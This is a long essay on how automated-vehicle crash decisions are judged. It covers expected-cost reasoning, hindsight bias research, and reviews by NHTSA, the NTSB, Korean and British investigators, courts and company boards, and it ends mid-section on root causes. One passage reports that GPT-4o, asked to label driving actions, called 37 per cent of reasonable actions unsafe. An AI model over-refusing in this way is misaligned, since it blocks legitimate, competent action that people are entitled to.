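A reviewer with weeks to spend can consider more options than software that must choose within a fraction of a second, so it seems fair to judge the decision only against options the software could have worked out in time. But if the system log shows that the planner never evaluates gentle braking, the design has a fault, which the developer can correct whether or not it affected this incident.

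### Whether the probabilities were sound

The software's probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. If it gives each of 1,000 objects a 0.05 probability of being debris, about 50 of them should be debris. A single incident can't test this, so reviewers need records of many similar objects, most of which the fleet passed without trouble.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If one object in 20 on a certain road is debris, software that gives every object there a 0.05 probability of being debris is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a bag from a lump of metal. Reviewers also have to ask whether the sensor data supported a more definite answer.

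In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never predicted that the woman would cross. If reviewers had taken its predictions as given, carrying on would have looked like the best option until shortly before the impact. As *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains, American courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what the defendant should have known. For an automated vehicle, the equivalent is what sound software could have worked out from the data its sensors had collected.

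If a single neural network does all the driving, it may not output a probability that reviewers can check. They can still run replays with edited objects to find how closely an object must resemble debris before the car brakes.

### Putting harms on one scale

Expected cost requires a single scale for a dented bumper, a broken leg and a death. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes the calculation as

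f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of a path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x|X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally.

Delay must also count against a choice, because otherwise the optimal choice would be never to set off. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, remark that staying stopped is the safest policy but isn't competent driving. They asked people to label 1,275 pairs of driving scenes and possible actions as unsafe, safe or reasonable. "Safe" meant legal and physically safe but not what a reasonable driver would do. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that is now old, and it called 37 per cent of the reasonable actions unsafe.

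When the researchers also gave the model similar cases from crash reports and ordinary drives, it correctly identified 53 per cent of the reasonable actions, up from 24 per cent. But the share of unsafe actions it caught fell from 72 to 50 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous action than to reject a sensible one, so even an automated review requires weighting the two kinds of mistake.

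A company could choose whatever prices made its car's decision look right. The best protection is to make the company record its prices before any incident and use them consistently. Reviewers can also check how far a price would have to move to change the answer. In the example, driving on would become the better choice only if a rear-end crash were priced above 250, five times the assumed figure, so a dispute over whether it should be 50 or 80 would make no difference.

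A harder objection is that adding up the harms doesn't show who bears them. Hard braking protects the people in the driverless car but increases the risk to the people behind, who had no say in the decision. A total can't show whether that is fair, so reviewers need to list the risk to each group alongside it.

### Decisions made before the last moment

The calculation so far starts when the car detects the object, but by then the car has already chosen its speed. Suppose that travelling at 90 km/h instead of 100 would halve the chance of a rear-end crash, reducing the expected damage from braking from 1 unit to 0.5. If the car meets one such object every 1,000 km, the lower speed prevents 0.5 units of expected damage over that distance and adds about 67 minutes to the journey. If 100 units represent £10,000 of damage, this saves £50, so the lower speed is worthwhile only if an hour's delay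 costs less than about £45.

That leaves out every other crash a lower speed would prevent, so the real case for slowing down is stronger. It still shows that a car can make the best choice in the last second after choosing its speed poorly, as the critics of Waymo's Santa Monica comparison suspected.

Reviewers can keep moving the starting point of the review back, from the car's speed to its route to the decision to operate near a school at all. Goodall points out that a programmer set the logic behind the car's choice months or years before the crash. This is a good reason to assess the software's rule across all the situations where it applies, rather than the one choice that ended badly. But that requires data on how often those situations arise, which perhaps only the developer has.

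### Crashes with no harmless option

Some philosophers and journalists have focused on cases in which every option hurts somebody. Goodall's paper was an early argument that engineers would have to deal with such cases. He argues that better sensors and software won't remove the problem, because even a perfect car can't avoid every crash.

In his main example, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into the car's lane. The car can steer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which he rates as a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course but otherwise leads to a severe one.

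Suppose, for illustration, that we score the harm of a moderate crash at 60 and a severe one at 100. Squeezing past the bus is then better than hitting it head-on only if the bus has more than a 40 per cent chance of correcting its course. Goodall describes that chance as low, so by these scores the car should hit the bus. But if the bus is full, hitting it does more harm, while the harm from leaving the bridge stays the same. Goodall asks whether the number of passengers should matter, and whether it should matter if they are children, and finds no agreed answer in ethics that a programmer could use.

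#### The German rules

In 2016, Germany's transport ministry, then known as BMVI, appointed a 14-member ethics commission that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017) sets out the commission's 20 rules. Under these rules, developers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. If harm is unavoidable, the software must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or "offset" victims against one another.

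The priority for people over property conflicts with minimizing expected cost. Suppose the debris in the example would only damage the car, while the rear-end crash might injure someone. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid braking however small the chance of injury, because it sets no probability threshold. The commission also had doubts, since property damage can include an oil spill from a tanker or a blackout across a city. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule was workable and would reduce harm in most cases.

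The commission lets developers program cars to reduce the number of injuries if this lowers the risk to every road user equally, even though the ban on offsetting victims seems to rule out adding up harm across people. The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody can tell who will suffer the rare side effects. The argument depends on everyone's risk falling equally, and a pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car may benefit less than its passengers. The commission also failed to agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can't save them all.

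A German court may find that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but wasn't culpable, given the circumstances. In one of its rules, the commission warns that such judgements, made afterwards about one case, can't readily be turned into instructions for software. A reviewer may likewise excuse a decision without recommending that the developer make it standard.

#### How much these cases matter

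The usual objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever occur, and for reviews this seems right. None of the real crashes described so far depended on a choice between two victims. The commission acknowledged in 2017 that cars lacked the information to reliably compare the harm from different crashes.

The better reply is about ordinary driving. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), also by Goodall, argues that even simple manoeuvres require the vehicle to decide whether the risk to itself and others is acceptable. A car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry must leave less room for one to leave more for the other. No one is hurt on most days, but when a fleet makes this choice millions of times, how it chooses will affect who gets hurt and how often. Reviewers are much more likely to see a case like this than a bus on a bridge.

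### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Judging a decision by what was known beforehand means setting aside how it turned out, which people find very difficult. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. A reviewer of the braking example could show both, overestimating the chance of a rear-end crash and judging the decision more harshly even with that chance fixed at 0.02.

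Kamin and Rachlinski tested hindsight bias with 76 Stanford students. Each student heard a 30-minute recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator to watch for floods in winter. One group heard it as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard it as a trial after a flood and decided whether the city should have hired one. All the students had to apply a threshold probability, much like the 0.01 in the debris example.

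According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 per cent of the planning group favoured hiring the operator, while 56.9 per cent of the trial groups, who knew of the flood, said that the city should have hired one. With 76 students in total, these percentages are probably 6 of 25 and 29 of 51, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The judge also warned some students in the trial groups about hindsight and told them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference.

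Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated the effect of outcomes on how people judge decisions by telling them the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients but usually relieves pain and adds five years of life. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Of eight students asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

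Twenty students is a tiny sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered a plan in advance and repeated the experiment online with 692 people. Outcomes still affected the ratings, even though each person saw only one version of a case and so couldn't compare the two outcomes or remember an earlier answer.

A later experiment by Baron and Hershey is the most troubling for crash reviewers. Forty people rated choices between gambles, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. When a man took a certain $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300, they rated his choice at 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told it would have won, although he received $200 either way. Counterfactual simulation also shows reviewers what would have happened under a different choice, so it could bias their view of whether the actual choice was sensible.

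#### When the outcome is evidence

Ignoring outcomes completely would be wrong. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome shows about how likely it was beforehand or how good the decision was.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the car's software badly underestimates debris, so that objects it gives a 0.05 probability of being debris are debris half the time. If the object turns out to be debris, the chance that the software has this fault rises to about 53 per cent. If it turns out to be a bag, the chance falls to between 5 and 6 per cent. The outcome is therefore evidence about the software's probabilities, and so about whether the decision was sound.

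Baron and Hershey accept using an outcome as evidence about the quality of a decision, particularly when the decision maker has a motive to mislead or had information that the judge lacks. The outcome should therefore matter less when the reviewer has a full system log, which shows most of the information the software had. A bad outcome is more reasonable grounds for suspicion when the company supplies only a summary.

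### Judging software and people for the same mistake

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame and causal responsibility for invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine.

When only one driver made a mistake, by wrongly taking over and swerving into the pedestrian, people blamed humans and machines about equally (averages of 53.36 and 49.78, a difference that could be due to chance). When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, people blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points in the first study.

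The machine's rating also depended on who else was driving. In the second study, a machine scored 75.56 when driving alone, 59.50 as main driver with a human backup, and 48.51 as backup to a human. Sharing blame between two drivers can't fully explain this, because in the first study the main machine driver scored 68.02 with another machine as backup but 57.22 with a human as backup.

The studies used short written stories, and people may think differently now that driverless taxis are common. There was no such gap in the third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Still, the result is a reason for caution in cases like Key Largo, where the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. The jury may have been right, but a reviewer who stops at the human's mistake may leave a software fault in all the other cars that run the same software.

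### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

Telling people to ignore the outcome is the easiest safeguard against hindsight bias and probably the weakest. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises people who review probation officers' cases to consider what was known at the time before giving feedback. That is good advice, but Kamin and Rachlinski cite several experiments in which warnings, rewards and appeals to try harder failed to remove the bias. Asking people to imagine other outcomes reduced it in some earlier studies, but not in their own.

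Hiding the outcome from reviewers should work better. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors judge the conduct before they learn the result, but they point out that jurors would still guess that something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial.

Driving logs could let reviewers judge a decision without knowing its outcome. Someone outside the review could cut the recording just before the decision and mix it with similar recordings that ended uneventfully. For each one, reviewers would write down their probabilities and what the car should do before seeing what happened. If 2 of 20 recordings come from crashes, reviewers can't assume that a pedestrian they see is about to step out. Whoever makes the cuts needs to follow a fixed rule, such as stopping every recording two seconds after an object first appears, because a cut chosen with the crash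 in mind could give the crash away.

There is a precedent in this field for hiding information from experts. The engineering firm that reconstructed the Chandler crashes for Waymo didn't know who its client was. Reviewers need to learn the outcome eventually, because it may show that a probability was wrong. They could then revise their first answers, as long as they explain what they learned from the outcome. Famous crashes are harder to disguise, so for those it would help to recruit reviewers who haven't followed the news.

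### Whether any official body uses this test

No official body appears to require that an automated vehicle make the optimal choice. NHTSA looks for unreasonable risk, the NTSB looks for probable cause, and the UN and British standards compare the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver. All of these allow a decision to be acceptable without being the best.

The German commission came closer in some respects. It wanted governments to license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving, and it wanted manufacturers to keep optimising their systems, including those already sold, where possible and reasonable. The first requirement compares automated with human driving across all traffic, and the second is a duty to improve the product, so neither tests a single choice. The commission also wanted an independent public agency to process the lessons from accidents.

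The nearest legal equivalent is the American judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence. If P is the probability of an injury, L the loss and B the burden of preventing it, a defendant who took no precaution may be liable when B is less than P × L. In the debris example, the expected burden of braking is 1 and the expected loss without braking is 5, so failing to brake would be negligent.

Taken literally, the formula would rule out any choice that had a cheaper alternative, which is very close to requiring the optimal choice. In practice, a court considers particular precautions that the defendant could have taken, and only after somebody has suffered damage. In the example, about 950 of every 1,000 cars that drove on would have hit nothing worse than a bag, so no court would ever review their decision.

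## Who gives the verdict

Official reviewers almost never declare that an automated vehicle made the correct choice, because their legal role is to look for a probable cause, a safety defect, a breach of the rules or a share of liability. Several reviewers can examine the same decision without ruling on whether it was reasonable.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, so their claim never reached a jury.

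| Reviewer | Question | Access to the vehicle's data | Independence | Output and legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company review board | Must we change the software or tell the regulator? | Full | None | An internal decision, which can lead to a recall |
| NHTSA | Is there a safety defect? | Can demand data from the company | Separate from the company | A recall, which it can order if the company refuses |
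| NTSB | What was the probable cause, and how can others prevent a repeat? | Can demand data, and the company helps to interpret it | Separate from the company and from NHTSA | A report and recommendations, with no binding force |
| South Korean investigators | What was the cause, and who was responsible? | Video and several recorders | A committee's secretariat and a state institute | Findings on cause and responsibility |
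| British inspectors (planned) | What was the cause, and how can the risk be reduced? | Can demand data and search premises | Civil servants, meant to act independently of government | A report and non-binding recommendations |
| Court | Did someone break the law or owe damages? | Whatever the parties obtain and present | Separate from both sides | A judgment that binds the parties |

### NHTSA and Avride's driving style

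NHTSA's defect investigators start with a preliminary evaluation. If it leaves serious questions open, they upgrade it to an engineering analysis and ask the company for more data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, announces one such upgrade, in an inquiry into whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, fails to warn the driver in time when visibility is poor. A company that accepts there is a defect files a recall report. If a company refuses to recall the vehicles, NHTSA can order a recall, and the company can contest the order in court.

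In May 2026 NHTSA opened an evaluation of Avride, whose automated cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the inquiry, describes its scope as about 200 vehicles and 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. In each crash, the automated driving system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat.

Investigators watched video of every crash. They saw cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, fail to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. They wrote that this behavior "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", and that the cars may also have broken traffic law.

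Calling a vehicle "too assertive" is the kind of judgement a driving examiner makes, and it comes closer to assessing the vehicle's choices than most official documents do. Assertiveness isn't a component that can break, and no federal standard sets a limit on it. Even so, someone who watches a car push into an occupied lane can reasonably call it too assertive without a formula.

The judgement is harder to defend when the gap was small but usable. Investigators could support it by measuring the gap and closing speed at each lane change and comparing them with human drivers' lane changes on the same roads. They would also need recordings of lane changes that didn't end in a crash. All 16 videos did, so investigators can't tell from them how often the software drives this way, and the reviewers knew the outcome before they judged the driving. NHTSA presents the wording only as a preliminary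 view and a reason to investigate.

Avride replied that most of the vehicles were travelling slowly and that many of the events were "precipitated by the actions of other road users", according to CarComplaints.com's *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated*. Other drivers may have caused some events by cutting in front of an Avride car, but NHTSA's complaint included how the software responded to such vehicles, and another driver's mistake doesn't excuse a poor response. Avride's reply is even weaker for the Avride cars that moved into an occupied lane themselves.

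### The company's own review board

Companies seldom publish how they review their own incidents, but Avride had to describe part of its process when it filed a recall in August. The chronology is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

On 26 June, NHTSA asked Avride for more information. The company's safety team then reassessed the incidents as a group, using records of near misses and of disengagements, in which the operator took over from the automated system. On 13 August the team identified a software fault that could make an Avride vehicle steer or merge into the next lane without yielding to another vehicle there or leaving it enough room. The team referred the matter to Avride's Safety Board, which decided the same day that the circumstances "warranted submitting this report to NHTSA".

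The board's decision was about a duty to notify, not whether the car should have changed lanes in any of the crashes. Avride's account doesn't name the board's members or state the standard they applied. Avride had better evidence than any outsider, including near misses that it doesn't have to report under the Standing General Order, but it also had the most to lose from the answer. A company can make a review somewhat more independent by hiring outsiders, as Cruise did, but it still chooses the firm and usually sets the questions.

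The recall is narrower than the inquiry. It covers only sideways movements, while NHTSA had also listed failures to slow for vehicles ahead and collisions with stationary objects. Avride also described what NHTSA had called assertiveness as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Engineers can work with that description more easily, but it makes the question of how boldly a car should drive sound like a question of accuracy.

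Avride says that software updates had resolved the fault on all 223 affected vehicles by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its evaluation and more than three months before Avride's board decided to report the fault as a defect. The regulator's questions seem to have prompted the formal verdict, even though the company gave it.

Even the number of incidents is unclear. NHTSA's opening document reports 16 incidents and lists 18 report numbers, three of which are versions of the same report. Avride's recall report says that NHTSA cited 21, perhaps because the later request for information covered more incidents.

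A recall has consequences that an internal decision does not. Alex Ansley, the head of NHTSA's recall management division, told Avride to file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. NHTSA can also question whether a recall worked, as it did with Waymo's school-bus recall in November (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

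### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB gathers facts through its party system. It invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to take part in an investigation, and it excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people with claims. Parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

The NTSB lists the city's police department and Waymo as the parties to its investigation of the Santa Monica crash. Waymo's engineers can explain what a log entry means, which an outsider might take months to work out. But the company under review also helps to gather the evidence and learns early what investigators are finding, while the injured girl's family can't join on the same terms. In the Tempe investigation, this arrangement put a senior member of Uber's programme in the group that examined Uber's software.

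A finding of probable cause is short, and investigators have to choose what to put in it. The Tempe finding left out the software's changing labels, so a reader who wants to know what the software did wrong will learn more from the body of the report than from its conclusion.

The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. The US Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days, but may decline them. US law bars the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, from civil suits for damages, although courts can admit factual material that its investigators collected. This gives the board more freedom to be frank about causes, but it also means an injured person can't show a jury the most thorough independent conclusion about the crash.

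### South Korea's investigators

South Korea has a committee for accidents involving automated vehicles. Its secretariat investigates crashes of vehicles with temporary permits and refers those that need closer analysis to a state vehicle-safety institute. *A Study on the Direction of Data Triggers and Elements* (Kang, Woo and colleagues, 2023) describes five cases that the institute examined between 2022 and September 2023. All five vehicles carried a test driver. The researchers work at the institute, and one headed its crash investigation office.

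The investigators combined video, data from the vehicles' recorders and measurements of the road. Unlike the NTSB, they were also trying to establish who was responsible. Their findings ranged well beyond the software:

- A car approached a school zone where it was not allowed to drive itself, warned its test driver and handed over control. The driver didn't notice. The car coasted into a road sign on a roundabout. The record stated that the driver had ended automated driving by turning the wheel, but investigators found that the driver had not touched the wheel until just before the impact.
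- A taxi hit the left rear of an automated car as both left a double left-turn lane. The car's rear wheel had crossed into the taxi's lane, at a point where the painted guide line curved sharply because of the junction's shape.
- A car's mirror hit that of a waiting vehicle. The test driver was driving and had left too little room.
- A car kept stopping and starting during a right turn, and a following vehicle hit it from behind. Other drivers often went straight on from the right-turn lane, so the software kept allowing for that. Investigators suggested changes to the road, such as marker posts. They also found that the software had not registered being hit.

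In the remaining case, a vehicle cut in front of an automated one that was pulling away from a bus stop, and the two touched. Investigators compared the acceleration the software had requested with the vehicle's speed over time. They judged that the automated vehicle had detected the other vehicle and controlled itself appropriately.

This is the closest of these findings to a declaration that the vehicle chose correctly, but Kang and colleagues don't say what "appropriately" was measured against. They don't compare the vehicle with a reference driver or simulate what would have happened if it had braked harder or waited longer at the stop. The finding is also the investigators' judgement, and the paper doesn't show that the committee adopted it as a formal verdict.

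The right-turn case shows why such a verdict is difficult. The software had good reason to hesitate, since drivers at that junction did go straight on from the turning lane, but its hesitation may also have contributed to the collision from behind. Investigators sensibly recommended changes to the junction, but this leaves open whether a vehicle should drive that way at similar junctions elsewhere.

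Kang and colleagues argue that investigators should concentrate on what a system perceived and how it controlled the vehicle, because the reasoning of machine-learning planning software is hard to recover afterwards. This is a sensible working rule, but a review limited to perception and control would find nothing wrong with a vehicle that perceived a gap accurately and steered into it smoothly when it should have waited.

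### Britain's statutory inspectors

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to appoint civil servants as a permanent body of inspectors to investigate the causes of automated vehicle incidents. Their main purpose is "identifying, improving understanding of, and reducing the risks of harm" from these vehicles. Establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose".

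They can investigate any incident that caused harm or could have caused it, so near misses are included. Their powers are considerable:

- They can require anyone to hand over information, or order them not to disturb evidence.
- They can search premises and operate computers there, normally with a warrant. They may seize an item only if recording it would be insufficient.
- They can require the police to share evidence, and to let them interview a witness before anyone else does, even if that witness is a suspect.

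Anyone who obstructs an inspector, or knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement in response to a formal demand, can face two years in prison. If these powers had applied to the Key Largo crash, an inspector could have searched Tesla's systems for the missing data instead of relying on the company's word.

An inspector may make a finding "from which blame or liability could be inferred" but may not express an opinion on either. For example, an inspector could write that the software had classified a child as a road sign and that the developer had known of this fault for two months. The report could not call the developer negligent, though most readers would infer negligence.

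The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, adds that inspectors will issue no sanctions and that nobody will have to follow their recommendations. The government is modelling them on Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators, which are independent units inside the Department for Transport. That department is also responsible for authorising automated vehicles, so an inspector may have to criticise an approval that colleagues granted. The government promises regulations to protect the inspectors' independence, and asks whether another body should oversee how they use their powers.

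A separate in-use regulator will handle enforcement. It can issue compliance notices, impose fines, and vary or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. When choosing a sanction, it will consider the incident's severity and cause, whether it had happened before, and whether the company had previously broken requirements. The government has not settled the maximum fine, but the options it lists include a fixed limit above £25 million and a share of turnover. Its later consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* suggests that the regulator might also consider the new safety principles when deciding whether to investigate or impose a sanction. Since those principles are built around the careful and competent driver, this regulator is more likely than the inspectors to judge how well a vehicle drove.

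None of this is operating yet. The official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on the inspectors' purpose "prospective", meaning that it is not in force. The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026 (Welsh Government, 2025), and GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reports that a further consultation was planned for the second half of the year. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Important details still depend on regulations, including whether inspectors must publish their reports and whether courts can use them.

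### Courts

A court decides only the claims that someone brings. In a civil case, the parties gather the evidence, each side usually hires its own experts, and a judge or jury chooses between their accounts. In Benavides v. Tesla, the jury divided fault between Tesla and the driver by percentage and awarded damages. Such a judgment binds the parties but doesn't normally require the company to change its software, although a large award gives it a reason to.

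In American product liability cases, a court sometimes comes closer to judging the vehicle's choice. In many states, a person claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an automated vehicle, this could mean showing that a different braking rule was feasible and would have prevented the injury. The court would then compare rules the developer could have chosen, without needing to decide whether braking was the best action at that moment.

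Most civil claims end in a settlement, often with confidential terms. The public and other developers then learn nothing from the case about how the software drove.

### Preventability reviews of truck crashes

Many American trucking and bus companies review their drivers' crashes and classify each as preventable or non-preventable. This is the nearest established practice to a verdict on a driver's choice. Under federal safety rules, a crash was preventable if a driver using normal judgement and foresight could have foreseen that it might happen, and could have avoided it by steps within the driver's control that did not risk another kind of mishap.

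The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates interstate trucks and buses, has run a permanent programme of such reviews since 2020. A company submits the police report and other evidence for a crash of an eligible type, such as being hit from behind or by someone driving the wrong way. Reviewers find the crash preventable, not preventable or undecided. If they find it not preventable, the agency leaves it out of the crash score that helps decide which companies to inspect. The finding doesn't assign legal liability.

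The test is stricter than asking who broke the law, because a driver with the right of way may still have been able to foresee and avoid the crash. It is more lenient than asking whether any physically possible action would have prevented the crash. It also covers the approach to a hazard, which in Santa Monica would mean judging whether a driver passing a queue outside a school should have foreseen that a child might cross. Waymo's comparison of reactions left that out.

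The definition is vague about how likely a crash has to be before a driver should foresee it. Almost any crash is foreseeable as a bare possibility, so reviewers have to set their own threshold. The federal programme also reviews a favourable selection of crashes, because companies choose which ones to submit and the eligible types mostly involve someone else's mistake. A high share of non-preventable findings would therefore be weak evidence of how well truck drivers drive in general.

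An operator of driverless cars could use the same test but would need different evidence. In the earlier example of a car that brakes for a shadow, the police report would show little more than a vehicle hit from behind, and a reviewer might well call the crash non-preventable. The system log would show that the car had no reason to brake.

### Whether reviewers would agree with each other

A verdict on driving is more credible if another qualified reviewer would have reached it independently. The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when most cases get the same verdict.

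Suppose two reviewers each look at 100 crashes and each call 90 of them non-preventable. They agree on 86 of the 100, which sounds high. But if each had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance. The verdict matters most for the crashes called preventable, and the two reviewers agree on only three of the ten that each puts in that group.

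How often reviewers agree is likely to depend on what they have to judge. Marking videos for Waymo's driver model was a fairly precise task, but two people's marks could still differ by almost 0.3 seconds without any discussion. That difference is about as large as the estimated gap between Waymo's car and its model driver in Santa Monica, although averaging over many videos reduces the effect of errors in single marks. "Inappropriate assertiveness" is a much looser category, so reviewers would probably disagree about it more often.

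Official documents rarely let outsiders check whether reviewers reached their verdicts independently. NHTSA's opening document on Avride names an investigator, a reviewer and an approver, but doesn't record whether each of them watched the videos and reached a view separately. If all three signed off on a single judgement, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Having two people classify the same videos without conferring would take little extra work, and any disagreements would show which crashes needed a closer look.

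### The argument for investigating without blame

The British inspectors and the NTSB both rest on the idea that an investigation learns more if it isn't trying to blame anyone. The argument has several steps, and each could fail:

1. Investigators need information that only the people involved can give them.
2. Those people will hold it back if it could be used to punish them.
3. A promise not to assign blame will make them more willing to talk.
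4. What they disclose will reveal causes that investigators would otherwise have missed.
5. Someone will act on those causes and prevent further harm.

Reviewers need information from people as well as from logs, a need that is easy to underestimate because automated vehicles record so much. In Tempe, for example, the log couldn't show how Uber supervised its operators. A log may also record that a remote agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus, but not how tired the agent was or how many other vehicles were waiting for help.

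Fear of punishment could plausibly lead such an agent, or an engineer who approved a faulty update, to say little. It explains a company's silence less well. A company may hide a fault to protect its permits or share price, and an inspector's promise not to assign blame doesn't protect either. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, and it isn't clear that they would have told a no-blame investigator any sooner.

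The promise also has to be believable. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an inspector who discloses information without authority commits a crime. But ministers can authorise disclosures by regulation and have yet to decide what courts may see, so a cautious lawyer might still advise an engineer to say no more than the law requires. The inspectors' power to compel evidence is a sensible backup, because it works even on people who don't trust the promise. But it is better at getting documents than candour, because an engineer can answer every question truthfully and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

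Of all the steps, investigators have the least control over whether anyone acts on their findings, because their recommendations aren't binding. Publishing the findings puts some pressure on the company, and a regulator can turn a good recommendation into a rule, but both can take years.

The main objection is that injured people are owed more than lessons. They may want compensation, an admission of fault or a penalty. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* lists "ensuring accountability" among the benefits of no-blame investigation, in the sense of shifting attention from individual culpability to the wider system. An injured person might reasonably not consider this accountability.

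The usual response is to give each aim to a separate body, as in the parallel investigations that Arnold and Perren describe, and leave accountability to the regulator and the police. Under the government's plans, a firewall will prevent the in-use regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. But inspectors are expected to reuse data that other regulators already hold, so that they don't ask a company for it twice.

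I think this reply mostly succeeds, provided that the bodies that assign blame are strong enough to do their own work. If the inspectors attract the best engineers and get the fullest account of a crash, the regulator and the injured person's lawyers may have to reconstruct it from worse evidence. Separating the inquiries protects what an engineer says in an interview, but there is much less reason to withhold the vehicle's log from the regulator and the lawyers, because the vehicle recorded it before anyone was interviewed and would have done so without any promise of protection.

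## From a finding to a software change

After reviewers find a fault, the developer has to work out how urgent it is, what caused it and how to correct it without making the vehicle worse at something else. In the US, the developer may also have to file a recall. Two minor collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, illustrate most of this process.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a turning lane. The pickup trailed at an angle and stuck out into the next lane, where a driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the cars were moving slightly faster than the pickup and nobody was hurt.

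### Triage and the search for similar events

Triage means sorting incidents by how urgently they need action. Engineers consider how badly someone could have been hurt, how often the situation arises, and whether other vehicles are likely to encounter it before a fix is ready. The Phoenix collisions would rank near the bottom if judged by damage alone, but Waymo still referred them to its Field Safety process and developed an expedited software update.

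Two collisions within minutes were good evidence that the error was repeatable, but not of how common it was, because both involved the same pickup. Waymo may also have been able to keep other cars away after the first collision. Several minutes is very little time for staff to understand a crash, but an automatic warning to nearby cars could go out before anyone understood it.

To find out how common a problem is, engineers need to search the fleet's logs for the situation, not just for collisions. In this case, they might look for any vehicle that moved for two seconds or more in a direction well away from where its body was pointing. Most of these encounters will have ended harmlessly because the odd vehicle was in another lane, but they show how often the problem arises, and engineers can use them later as tests.

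This kind of search relies on the software's own list of objects. If the software had recorded the tow truck and pickup as one long vehicle, the search would miss them. Engineers can avoid this by running newer perception software on the raw sensor data, if the company kept it. Waymo concluded that such encounters were exceptionally rare, but it didn't publish a count or describe how it had searched for them.

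### Finding the root cause

A root cause is a fault whose correction would prevent other incidents as well as the one under review. Waymo explains in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck kept facing different directions.

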